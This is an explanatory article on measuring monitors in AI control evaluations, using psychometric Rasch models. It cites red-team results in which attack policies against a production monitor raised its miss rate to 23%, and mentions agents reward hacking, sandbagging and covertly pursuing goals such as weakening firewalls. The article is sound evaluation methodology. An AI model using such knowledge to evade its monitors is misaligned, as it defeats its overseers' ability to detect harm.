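# Separating monitor skill from attacker strength in AI control evaluations

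## What a monitor evaluation measures

An AI control evaluation tests whether a monitor can detect harmful behaviour by an AI agent. An agent is a language model that carries out a task on its own, for instance by running commands and editing files. A monitor is a second system, usually also a language model, that reads the record of what the agent did and either flags it or lets it pass. Evaluators deliberately produce attempts at harm and count how many the monitor flags. That count depends on both the monitor's skill and how hard the attempts are to detect. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities with tests, has long dealt with the same kind of problem. Its latent-trait models explain test results by unobserved quantities such as skill and difficulty, and may offer a way to separate the two influences.

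AI developers already run monitors on their own agents. OpenAI uses several layers of them on its internal traffic so that staff can intervene before an incident escalates (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) has built an internal prototype that reviews the work of coding agents and reports its findings to people, and has used it to analyse a million coding tasks. Anyone who relies on such a system will want to know how much it misses. Recorded incidents give some evidence, and OpenAI tests its monitors on these as well as on simulated attacks. But before a model is deployed, there are usually no real examples of the harms in question, so evaluators must test the monitor on substitutes (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, 2026).

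### Who takes part

A control evaluation involves an agent, a monitor and two groups of people, who may work for the same organisation. The evaluators design the test and count the results. The red team plays the adversary and tries to get harmful behaviour past the monitor. Griffin and colleagues trace the method to *AI Control*, a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues.

The evaluators first set a task, which consists of a computer environment, an ordinary job that a user might request, and a harmful goal that stands in for the kind of damage the monitor ought to prevent. In LinuxArena, a collection of such tasks that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed with the company EquiStamp, the agent works on a real Linux machine. Its ordinary job involves software engineering or system administration, and its harmful goal might be to weaken a firewall rule.

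The red team then supplies an attack policy, a procedure that takes a task and produces a transcript of attempted harm. The monitor reads this transcript, which contains the messages, the agent's actions, the responses of its tools and, in many tests, the agent's written reasoning. The red team can run one policy on many tasks and compare several policies on the same task. Griffin and colleagues, for example, ran different attack policies on a fixed set of 30 tasks.

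In the last step, the monitor judges the transcript. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes one version of this step. The monitor receives the ordinary job, an instruction on what to look for, and the transcript, but not the instruction that gave the agent its harmful goal. It then gives a probability, from 0 to 1, that the transcript should be flagged, and the evaluators choose a threshold above which the answer counts as a flag.

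A control evaluation concerns what would happen if an agent tried to do harm. It gives no evidence on whether an agent would try of its own accord, because the red team arranges the attempts. It also covers only part of what would happen. METR's framework for assessing monitoring, as Griffin and colleagues quote it, has four questions: which agents the monitoring covers, whether agents can break the monitor, whether they can hide attacks from it, and whether they can get an attack past the human reviewers after the monitor has flagged it. The rates defined below bear on the third.

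### Catch rate, miss rate and false-positive rate

Suppose that a monitor reads 100 attack transcripts and 100 harmless ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack transcripts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of attack transcripts that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, which many papers call the "false negative rate", is one minus the catch rate, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Each rate uses only its own row of the table, so changing the number of harmless transcripts would not change the expected catch rate.

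The second row is needed because a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100% and is useless. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same problem in chatbot tests. A chatbot that refuses every sensitive request, including the legitimate ones, will look very robust if the testers count only refusals, so the chapter asks for harmless items in every such test. Evaluators of monitors commonly fix the false-positive rate first and then measure the catch rate. METR sets its threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the true cases in an earlier METR dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts, according to METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). The true cases were transcripts that showed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored)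 or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The 5% is a convention. *Monitoring benchmark for AI control*, a proposal for a standard set of attack transcripts, allows only 1%.

Evaluators also have to decide which attempts belong in the first row, because some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Griffin and colleagues count only the transcripts in which the attack reached its harmful goal. Other evaluators report the share of all attempts that both reached the goal and escaped the monitor, often called the "stealth rate". If 80 attacks out of 100 reach their goal and the monitor passes 8 of those 80, the miss rate is 10% and the stealth rate is 8%. If only 20 reach their goal and the monitor passes 2 of them, the miss rate is still 10%, but the stealth rate falls to 2%.

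Developers now report results of this kind in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, includes two such evaluations. Griffin and colleagues point to another in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17.

In one of its two evaluations, a set of 24 tasks from the SHADE-Arena benchmark, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a stealth rate of 16% to 17% when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic treats this as a measurement of the agent, and takes its results on such covert tasks as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor than others. Griffin and colleagues use nearly the same procedure to measure a monitor. Both uses are legitimate, provided that the monitor stays fixed when comparing agents and the agent stays fixed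 when comparing monitors. Anthropic ran its comparison models against the same monitor, so the models within that system card can be ranked. But it had upgraded the monitor since its previous cards, so a reader comparing the new percentage with an older one cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the agent and how much from the new monitor.

### Two monitors, two attack sets

Suppose two monitors are tested on attack sets with no attacks in common. Monitor A catches 90% of the transcripts in attack set 1. Monitor B, in a different study with a different red team, catches 70% of the transcripts in attack set 2. Both have a false-positive rate of 5%. These results don't show which monitor is better, because the attacks in set 2 may have been harder to detect.

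These figures don't answer the question. To show why, the table below gives three invented outcomes for the two missing tests, monitor A on set 2 and monitor B on set 1.

| | A on set 1 (observed) | A on set 2 (missing) | B on set 1 (missing) | B on set 2 (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 90% | 80% | 84% | 70% |
| B is better | 90% | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Neither is better | 90% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

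The observed columns are identical in every row. In the top row, monitor A is better than monitor B on both sets, and set 2 is somewhat harder than set 1. In the middle row, set 2 is so much harder that monitor A would catch only half of its attacks, and monitor B is better on both sets despite its lower observed score. In the bottom row, the monitors are equally good, and the whole 20-percentage-point gap comes from the difference in attacks.

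Using ten thousand transcripts per study instead of a hundred would make the 90% and the 70% more precise, but all three rows would fit them as well as before. The studies lack a link between them, and whether a set of tests contains one depends on how the evaluators designed it. The middle row is plausible, since Griffin and colleagues raised a single monitor's miss rate from 0.2% to 23.0% by changing only the attack policy.

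The same ambiguity affects a single study with a reassuring result. *Monitoring benchmark for AI control* points out that a high safety score could result from either a strong monitor or a weak attacker. To address this, it proposes a fixed set of attack transcripts, graded by difficulty, on which anyone could test a monitor.

### The comparison with school exams

Schools meet this problem whenever pupils sit different exams. Suppose one pupil scores 90 on the first exam and another scores 70 on the second. If the exams are equally difficult, the first pupil did better. But if a pupil who scores 90 on the first exam would typically score 60 on the second, the pupil with 70 is stronger. Examiners can compare the two pupils only if they know how difficult the exams are relative to each other.

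Difficulty is hard to measure because the obvious evidence for it is again a set of scores, which also depend on ability. If a class averages 55, the exam may have been hard or the class may be weak. Latent-trait models, also called item response theory, address this by estimating ability and difficulty together. They place each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, using the positions that best account for the whole pattern of right and wrong answers.

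In a monitor evaluation, the monitor takes the place of the pupil, an attack transcript takes the place of a question, and a flag counts as a right answer. The pupil's ability becomes monitor skill, usually written θ (theta), and the question's difficulty becomes attack strength, b. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab draws a very similar analogy, but its examinee is an AI model that has to resist an attack rather than a monitor that has to notice one. The chapter compares much present red-teaming to assessing a student with whatever questions come to mind, without planning the test or knowing how hard the questions are. It also applies the familiar point that exam questions nearly everyone answers correctly reveal little about who is best. In the same way, a set of weak attacks cannot separate two good monitors.

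The comparison is imperfect in at least two respects. First, an exam board writes questions to spread pupils out along the scale, whereas a red team usually wants to get past the monitor, and the difficulty of its attacks depends on how long and how well it worked. Two red teams may therefore unintentionally produce attacks of very different difficulty. Second, the comparison doesn't account for the false-positive rate. A monitor can flag everything, like a pupil who answers "true" to every question in a true-or-false exam, and a model that uses only the attack transcripts will count this as skill.

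### The logit

Latent-trait models do not work with percentages directly, because equal steps in percentage points can mean very different things. A monitor that improves from 50% to 59% has cut its misses from 50 in a hundred to 41. A monitor that improves from 90% to 99% has also gained nine points, and it has cut its misses from 10 in a hundred to 1. The logit is a unit that takes account of this. For a share p it is the natural logarithm of the odds:

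logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds are the ratio of catches to misses. Three conversions show the calculation:

| Catch rate | Odds of a catch | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1 | ln 1 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 | ln 99 ≈ 4.60 |

On this scale, the step from 90% to 99% is 2.40 logits, slightly more than the 2.20 logits from 50% to 90%, even though it covers only 9 percentage points rather than 40. Catch rates below 50% have negative logits, and the scale is symmetrical around 50%, so a catch rate of 10% is −2.20 logits. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and a catch rate of exactly 100% has no finite logit because calculating it would require dividing by zero. The formula for converting a logit x back to a share p is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

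In logits, monitor A's 90% becomes 2.20 and monitor B's 70% becomes 0.85, a gap of 1.35. The monitors faced different sets of attacks, so converting to logits is not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to the monitors and how much to the attacks.

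## Why raw catch rates cannot be compared across studies

Converting the catch rates to logits left a gap of 1.35 between monitor A and monitor B, with no way to tell how much of it came from the monitors. The most obvious alternative explanation is that the monitors may have faced different attacks. Two studies can also differ in how they count successes, how they treat failed attempts and what mix of cases they include, all of which affect the published rate.

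### Attack strength

Griffin and colleagues measured the effect of the attacks by changing only the attack policy. They tested a single monitor, which runs on the language model GPT-5.4 and which OpenAI had earlier used in production. They also used the same 30 tasks throughout, all involving an agent that manages cloud infrastructure. The red team had four policies, A to D, and developed B, C and D at several levels of effort. It never saw the tested monitor's verdicts while developing them.

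The miss rates below again cover only attacks that reached their goal. The brackets give 95% intervals, which Griffin and colleagues calculated by randomly resampling the tasks, transcripts and monitor readings 2,000 times and recording how much the rate varied.

| Attack policy | Transcripts at highest miss rate | Miss rate in a light test | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 0.2% (0.0 to 1.2) | 0.2% (one level only) |
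| B | 270 | 1.3% (0.0 to 3.1) | 6.4% (2.6 to 11.1) |
| C | 180 | 5.1% (1.7 to 9.6) | 20.8% (12.5 to 29.6) |
| D | 100 | not included | 23.0% (10.8 to 36.8) |

The monitor's miss rate would have been at most 5.1% in a light test with policy A and the lightest versions of B and C, but it was 23.0% in the full test. Two evaluators could therefore have reported catch rates of about 95% and 77% for the same monitor on the same tasks.

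The intervals for policies C and D in the table overlap almost entirely, so the results don't show which is stronger. But policy A's interval lies wholly below the intervals for the other three policies' highest miss rates. In logits, the catch rate against policy A (99.8%) is 6.2 and the catch rate against policy D (77.0%) is 1.2, a gap of 5.0. Even the closest ends of those intervals, miss rates of 1.2% and 10.8%, are 2.3 logits apart, which is more than the 1.35 logits between the two monitors in the invented example.

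The figure for policy D warrants more caution than the others. Its 100 transcripts came from a preselected set of attacks that had already succeeded. Griffin and colleagues did not rerun the final versions, and used a language model to judge whether they would still succeed. Policy C had a miss rate of 20.8% without this preselection, so the main result doesn't depend on policy D.

The amount of work a red team puts in can matter as much as the choice of policy. With more effort, the miss rate for policy C rose from 5.1% to 20.8%. Griffin and colleagues also report that they had little success strengthening the attacks for several weeks. A red team that used only the attacks from earlier work would have found a miss rate of 0.5% or less, and might have concluded that the monitor was robust. Two studies that name the same kind of attack may therefore have used attacks of very different strength.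 The ranking of the policies also varied by task and monitor, which makes attack strength harder to describe with a single number.

### Compression near 100%

Even when two monitors face the same attacks, the difference between their catch rates depends on how strong those attacks are. Suppose monitor X's log-odds of catching an attack are always 2 logits above monitor Y's. Against weak attacks, their logits are 5 and 3, so X catches about 99% of attacks and Y about 95%, a difference of 4 percentage points. Against strong attacks, both fall by 4 logits, to 1 and −1, so X catches about 73% and Y about 27%, a difference of 46 points.

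| | Monitor X | Monitor Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks, logit | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Weak attacks, catch rate | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 points |
| Strong attacks, logit | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Strong attacks, catch rate | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 points |

The monitors are equally far apart in both tests, but the difference in percentage points is more than ten times as large against the strong attacks. The difference is smaller against the weak attacks because no catch rate can exceed 100%. Monitor Y misses fewer than five weak attacks in a hundred, so no other monitor can beat it by more than five points. Against Policy A, the monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested missed 0.2% of attacks, so a perfect monitor would have scored only 0.2 points higher.

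Comparing miss rates instead of catch rates doesn't solve the problem. Monitor Y misses about seven times as many weak attacks as monitor X (4.7% versus 0.7%), but less than three times as many strong attacks (73.1% versus 26.9%). Only the ratio of the odds stays constant. X's odds of catching an attack are e², or about 7.4, times Y's in both the weak test (about 148 versus 20) and the strong test (2.7 versus 0.37).

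Two studies may therefore have found the same difference in monitor skill even if one reports a 4-point gap in catch rate between its two monitors and the other reports a 46-point gap.

Very strong attacks also shrink the gap between the monitors. If the attacks lowered both monitors' catch rates by another 4 logits, the rates would be 4.7% and 0.7%, and the gap would again be 4 points. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that a chatbot test made up only of expert attacks may not distinguish the weaker systems from one another. The example with X and Y assumes that stronger attacks lower both monitors' catch rates by the same number of logits, which may not be true of real monitors.

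### Single tries and best-of-many

Studies also differ in what they count as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Such research usually reports an "attack success rate", which is typically the share of goals the attacker reached rather than the share of attempts that worked. The attacker may have had many attempts at each goal.

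In one published comparison, one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and checked whether it was harmful. For the second, they generated only one response to each request.

The effect of repetition is easy to calculate. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is:

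1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in K = 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The 89% and the 31% therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them is not evidence of which method works better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. They took 160 unaltered requests from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, with settings that make responses vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 31% for single responses to the same requests, and 88% for its most successful jailbreak method. The two studies used different judges of success, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent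 advantage may have come from the number of tries.

A reader usually can't convert between single-try and best-of-50 success rates. Suppose each of ten goals has a 10% chance of success on every try. The single-try rate is 10%, and the best-of-50 rate is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If instead one goal succeeds every time and the other nine never do, both rates are 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. When they varied a chatbot's sampling settings, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the responses became more random. The average chance of success hardly changed, but fewer requests had a chance close to zero. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends that evaluators estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, because this variation determines the best-of-K rate for every K.

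Suppose a monitor misses 5% of attack transcripts on every task, and the red team makes ten independent attempts at each task. At least one attempt will get through on about 40% of the tasks (1 − 0.95^10). For the same monitor and the same attacks, one study could report a 5% miss rate by counting attempts, and another could report 40% by counting tasks with at least one miss. Griffin and colleagues count single tries, so their miss rate is the share of individual monitor readings that fail to flag a successful attack.

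### Errors in judging success

Evaluators also need a way to decide whether an attack reached its goal. They often use a set of rules or another language model, which acts as a judge and is separate from the monitor. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected measured rate is then:

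t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and mistakes 16% of the failures for successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% and mistakes 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The systems are equally vulnerable, but the second appears 14 percentage points worse. This can happen even when the same judge has equal overall accuracy on both systems, because the proportions of the two kinds of mistake can differ.

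Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite jailbreak results from 2024 in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model judged the same kind of attack, the rates were 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

In a monitor evaluation, the judge determines which transcripts count towards the catch rate. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of successful attacks, but a tenth of the transcripts that the judge accepts as successful attacks did no harm, and the monitor passes 80% of those. The measured miss rate will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. Most of that figure comes from the judge's errors, and a study with a better judge would report a much lower miss rate for the same monitor.

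### Failed and refused attempts

Studies also differ in how they count failed attacks. Griffin and colleagues leave failures out of their main miss rate, but they also calculate a stricter rate that adds the flagged failures to the total. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 attacks reach their goal and the monitor flags 72 of those 80, so the main miss rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If the monitor also flags 15 of the 20 failures, the stricter rate is 8 out of 95, or 8.4%.

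In their own data, the stricter rule lowered the highest rate from 6.4% to 5.4% for policy B and from 20.8% to 17.5% for policy C. They could not apply it to policy D, whose preselected set contained no failed attempts. Both changes are about 0.2 logits, which is small compared with the effect of the attack policy. The changes are small partly because about four in five attempts reached their goal, which left few failures to add. In a second environment, policy C reached its goal only about half the time, and the stricter rule lowered its highest rate from 0.7% to 0.3%. Misses were so rare there that both figures are very uncertain.

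A good argument for the stricter rule is that a flagged failure may lead human reviewers to investigate the agent and stop it before it tries again, which is the monitor's purpose. The stricter rule also removes the red team's incentive to turn flagged successes into flagged failures. If 40 of the 72 flagged successes in the example had been flagged failures, the main rate would have doubled to 8 out of 40, or 20%, with no additional attack getting through, while the stricter rate would have stayed at 8 out of 95. However, a failed attempt may give reviewers too little evidence to act on, so it may be wrong to count every flagged failure as a full catch. Griffin and colleagues present the two rules as opposite assumptions about how much a failed attempt incriminates the agent.

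The model that plays the attacker may also refuse to pursue the harmful goal. Like failed attacks, refusals lower the stealth rate (the share of all attempts that succeed undetected), so frequent refusals can be mistaken for good monitoring.

Evaluators have no standard way of counting refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers tests of AI agents on security tasks, uses two rules. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it keeps refused attempts in the results as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. For BOTS v1, a test of defensive skills, it counts a refusal anywhere in the transcript towards the refusal rate, even if the agent later answers correctly and receives points.

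Excluding every transcript that contains a refusal doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can refuse in words and still carry out the harmful action. The ASB benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent uses a harmful tool. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that between 5% and 28% of those successes also contained a refusal. The paper therefore gives two success rates, one that includes these cases and one that doesn't.

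### The mix of cases

A catch rate is an average over the cases in a study, so it changes with the proportions of easy and hard ones. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect, and their term for the catch rate is "sensitivity", the share of ill people whom a test identifies. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how well a test works in practice.

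*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why a test's measured sensitivity depends on who is tested. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests err most often on people close to the cut-off between ill and healthy. A study with many advanced cases has fewer people near the cut-off, so the test appears more sensitive. A pregnancy test would seem to work better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example, the same test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% in hospital patients and 72% in the general population.

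A large English trial of a blood test for many types of cancer found differences of this kind. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three annual rounds of screening, each with more than 60,000 people. Specificity stayed between 99.5% and 99.6%, but sensitivity fell from 37.2% in the first round to 27.1% in the second and 26.7% in the third. The first round included a backlog of undetected cancers. Later rounds had to find newer cancers and those missed earlier, which may have been less advanced or harder to detect. Over all three rounds, sensitivity ranged from 88.9% for cancers of the liver and bile duct to 2.5% for melanoma.

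*Can Circulating Tumor DNA Support a Successful Screening Test for Early Cancer Detection?* reports that an earlier study of the company's test, which compared people with known cancers to people without cancer, found a sensitivity of around 52%. *Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection* gives the sensitivity by stage, which rose from 16.8% at stage 1 to 90.1% at stage 4. The trial had a lower sensitivity than the earlier study, even though stages 1 and 2 made up about 57% of the cancers in both the earlier study and the trial's first round. Other differences probably mattered more, such as the types of cancer and the counting rule. The trial counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 12 months of the blood sample, including any that developed after it. Two sets of cases can therefore match on an important characteristic and still differ in difficulty.

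The mix of weak and strong attacks in a test set can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose monitor X catches 99.3% of weak attacks and 73.1% of strong ones, while monitor Y catches 95.3% and 26.9%. If one study tests X on attacks that are 90% strong and another tests Y on attacks that are 90% weak, X will catch about 76% and Y about 88%, although X is better at catching both kinds.

Testing both monitors on the same mix of attacks ranks them correctly but understates the difference in skill. On a set with equal numbers of weak and strong attacks, X catches 86.2% and Y catches 61.1%. Those rates are 1.4 logits apart, but the monitors are 2 logits apart on each kind of attack. To get the correct figure, an evaluator has to take the logits before combining the two kinds, which is possible only if the study reports a separate catch rate for each.

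Medical researchers have a partial remedy. Usher-Smith and colleagues point to STARD, a reporting standard that calls for diagnostic studies to describe how severe the disease was in their participants. Doctors can often determine severity without the test under study, for instance by staging a tumour from scans and tissue samples. Evaluators of monitors usually have no such independent measure, so they have to infer an attack's strength from how often monitors miss it.

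### What a raw rate can still show

A raw catch rate accurately describes how one monitor did on one set of attacks under one scoring rule. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from claims that go beyond the observed cases. "Monitor A caught 90% of attack set 1" is a description, while "Monitor A is better than monitor B" is a broader claim that needs evidence that both studies estimated comparable quantities and measured them accurately.

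A high miss rate is enough to prove that a monitor has a weakness, provided that the attacks reached their goal. Policy C produced a miss rate of about one in five, so the monitor that Griffin and colleagues tested is not reliable against every attack on those tasks, however other studies choose or score their attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". A low miss rate does not prove that a monitor has no weakness, because a stronger set of attacks might have raised it. Either result may not predict what would happen with a real agent in deployment.

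Raw catch rates can be compared within a single study. If two monitors read the same transcripts and have the same false-positive rate, the one with the higher catch rate did better on that set, although it may not do better on another. A developer can also rerun a fixed set of attacks after each change to a monitor to check whether it has become worse at catching them. If the monitor already catches nearly all of them, though, even a large improvement will hardly change the rate.

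## A model with one number for the monitor and one for the attack

The simplest latent-trait model has one number for each monitor, its skill θ, and one number for each attack, its strength b. The probability of a catch depends only on the difference between them:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published this model in 1960 for intelligence tests, and it is now called the Rasch model. θ − b is the monitor's lead over the attack in logits, and the rest of the formula converts that lead into the probability of a catch. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%, so an attack's strength is the skill at which a monitor would catch it half the time. Raising θ by one logit multiplies the odds of a catch by e (about 2.72), and raising b by one logit divides them by e.

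The table gives the catch probabilities for three invented monitors and three invented attacks.

| | Weak attack (b = −2) | Medium attack (b = 0) | Strong attack (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 (θ = 0) | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Monitor 2 (θ = 1) | 95.3% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Monitor 3 (θ = 3) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 73.1% |

Monitor 2 has the same chance against the medium attack as monitor 3 has against the strong one, because each monitor's skill exceeds the attack's strength by 1 logit. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave all nine probabilities unchanged. A skill of 0 therefore does not mean "no skill", and a skill of 2 is not twice a skill of 1. Only differences are meaningful, and whether the data determine them depends on the test's design.

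An "attack" in this model can be a single transcript or all the transcripts that one policy produced on a task. Giving the whole group one value of b assumes that its transcripts are equally hard to catch.

### What the model assumes

In *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers*, Rasch wrote the model in terms of the odds of a right answer, which equal the person's ability multiplied by the question's easiness. Taking logarithms turns this product into θ − b. Rasch called the product rule "rather bold, possibly even artificial". He could not check it directly, because measuring one person's probability of answering a question correctly would require asking it many times, and people remember a question after a few repetitions.

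Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that a system with no memory between queries can answer the same item many times, as long as its outputs vary at random. Evaluators can therefore often run each monitor on the same transcript a hundred times and compare the resulting rates with the model's predictions. Suppose monitor 1 catches the weak attack 88.1% of the time and the medium attack 50% of the time, and monitor 2 catches the weak attack 95.3% of the time. The model then predicts that monitor 2 will catch the medium attack 73.1% of the time. A measured rate of 40% would refute the model. The check is less useful for a monitor that nearly always repeats its verdict on a given transcript.

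The model also assumes that the verdicts are independent once θ and b are fixed. Rasch reports that psychologists found this startling because answers to different questions usually correlate strongly. He replied that the model itself produces such correlations, since more able people do better on most questions. Similarly, monitors may miss the same attacks simply because those attacks are strong. But two monitors that run on the same language model may share more misses than attack strength explains, which would violate the assumption.

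### Comparing two monitors without reference to the attack

Suppose monitors 1 and 3 read the same attack. Their logits are:

logit P(monitor 3 catches it) = θ₃ − b

logit P(monitor 1 catches it) = θ₁ − b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b and leaves θ₃ − θ₁. In the table, this difference is 3 logits for every attack (5 − 2, 3 − 0 and 1 − (−2)), although the gap in percentage points ranges from 11 to 61. Similarly, subtracting the lines for two attacks against the same monitor removes θ.

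Rasch called this property "specific objectivity". *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) says that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions the examiner used or on who else took the test. *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977) gives an example from physics. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, pressure is proportional to absolute temperature divided by volume. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the pressure in a container of any size, so an experimenter can compare two temperatures without knowing the volume, as long as the volume stays fixed.

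"Specific" means that the property holds only for the collection of people and questions, or monitors and attacks, that the model fits. A difference between two monitors that is constant across policies A to D may not hold for a fifth policy.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the parameters of latent-trait models in AI evaluation depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks supplied the data. Rasch's algebra applies only where the model is correct, so the objection doesn't contradict it, but it is a good reason not to assume that the property holds. Rasch tested the property by dividing the data into groups and estimating the same comparison in each. An evaluator could likewise estimate θ₃ − θ₁ separately for each attack policy. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the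 model is wrong for those monitors and attacks.

### Totals and how they remove attack strength

In the Rasch model, a monitor's total number of catches is a sufficient statistic for its skill, θ. If an evaluator knows the strength of each attack and how many the monitor caught, knowing which ones it caught adds no information about θ.

Suppose a monitor reads the three attacks in the table and catches exactly one. The probability that it caught a particular attack is proportional to e^(−b), which is 7.39 for the weak attack, 1 for the medium one and 0.14 for the strong one. The probabilities are therefore 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. They don't depend on θ, so they are the same for a poor monitor as for an excellent one.

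A monitor that catches only the strong attack therefore gets the same skill estimate as one that catches only the weak attack. The first monitor caught a harder attack, but it also missed two easier ones. The model implies that this pattern is rare, so an evaluator who sees it often should doubt the model. The same number of catches gives the same estimate only when the monitors read the same attacks, because catching one of three strong attacks is better evidence of skill than catching one of three weak ones.

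Stanford AIMS Lab gives a theorem that if the probability of success depends only on θ − b and rises with it, the total score is sufficient only when the curve is logistic. The lab concludes that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust average scores. This is sound advice for evaluators who want to use the average to measure skill, but reporting a catch rate as a description of one test doesn't require such a model.

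Totals can also remove attack strength from the comparison of monitors. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 read an attack of unknown strength b. Multiplying their probabilities gives four outcomes, all with the same denominator, D = (1 + e^(θ₁ − b)) × (1 + e^(θ₂ − b)):

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither catches it | 1 / D |
| Only monitor 1 catches it | e^(θ₁ − b) / D |
| Only monitor 2 catches it | e^(θ₂ − b) / D |
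| Both catch it | e^(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2b) / D |

Now consider only the attacks with a total of one catch. The probability that monitor 1 made the catch is the second row divided by the sum of the second and third:

e^(θ₁ − b) / (e^(θ₁ − b) + e^(θ₂ − b)) = e^(θ₁) / (e^(θ₁) + e^(θ₂))

D cancels, and so does e^(−b), which appears in every term. Attacks that both monitors caught or both missed drop out, because a total of 0 or 2 allows only one outcome. The likelihood of the remaining data depends only on the two monitors' skills. If monitor 1 alone caught m attacks and monitor 2 alone caught n, the best estimate of θ₁ − θ₂ is ln(m/n).

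Suppose two monitors read the same 200 attacks. Both catch 120 of them, neither catches 30, monitor 1 alone catches 40 and monitor 2 alone catches 10. The estimated difference in skill is ln(40/10), or 1.39 logits, even if all 200 attacks differ in strength. The overall catch rates are 80% and 65%, which are only 0.77 logits apart. Under the Rasch model, 1.39 is the right estimate, because averaging over attacks of different strength shrinks the gap between the overall rates.

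With more than two monitors, the evaluator conditions on s, the number of monitors that caught each attack. The probability that a particular group of s monitors made the catches is then e raised to the sum of their skills, divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible group of s monitors. The formula again doesn't contain b, because the factor e^(−sb) is common to the numerator and every term of the denominator and cancels.

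This cancellation surprised the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch when Rasch explained a related model for reading tests to him in 1959. Frisch's reaction led Rasch to ask which other models shared the property. In practice, Rasch could use the cancellation to compare questions but not people, because the tests had only 17 or 18 questions. Monitor evaluations, by contrast, tend to have many attack transcripts and few monitors, so the method is better suited to comparing monitors than attacks.

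### Bradley-Terry and Elo

Sports and games have a closely related model. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player i has a positive "worth" πᵢ, and the probability that player i beats player j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952 for experiments such as taste tests, in which people choose between two products. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with a 1929 version for chess.

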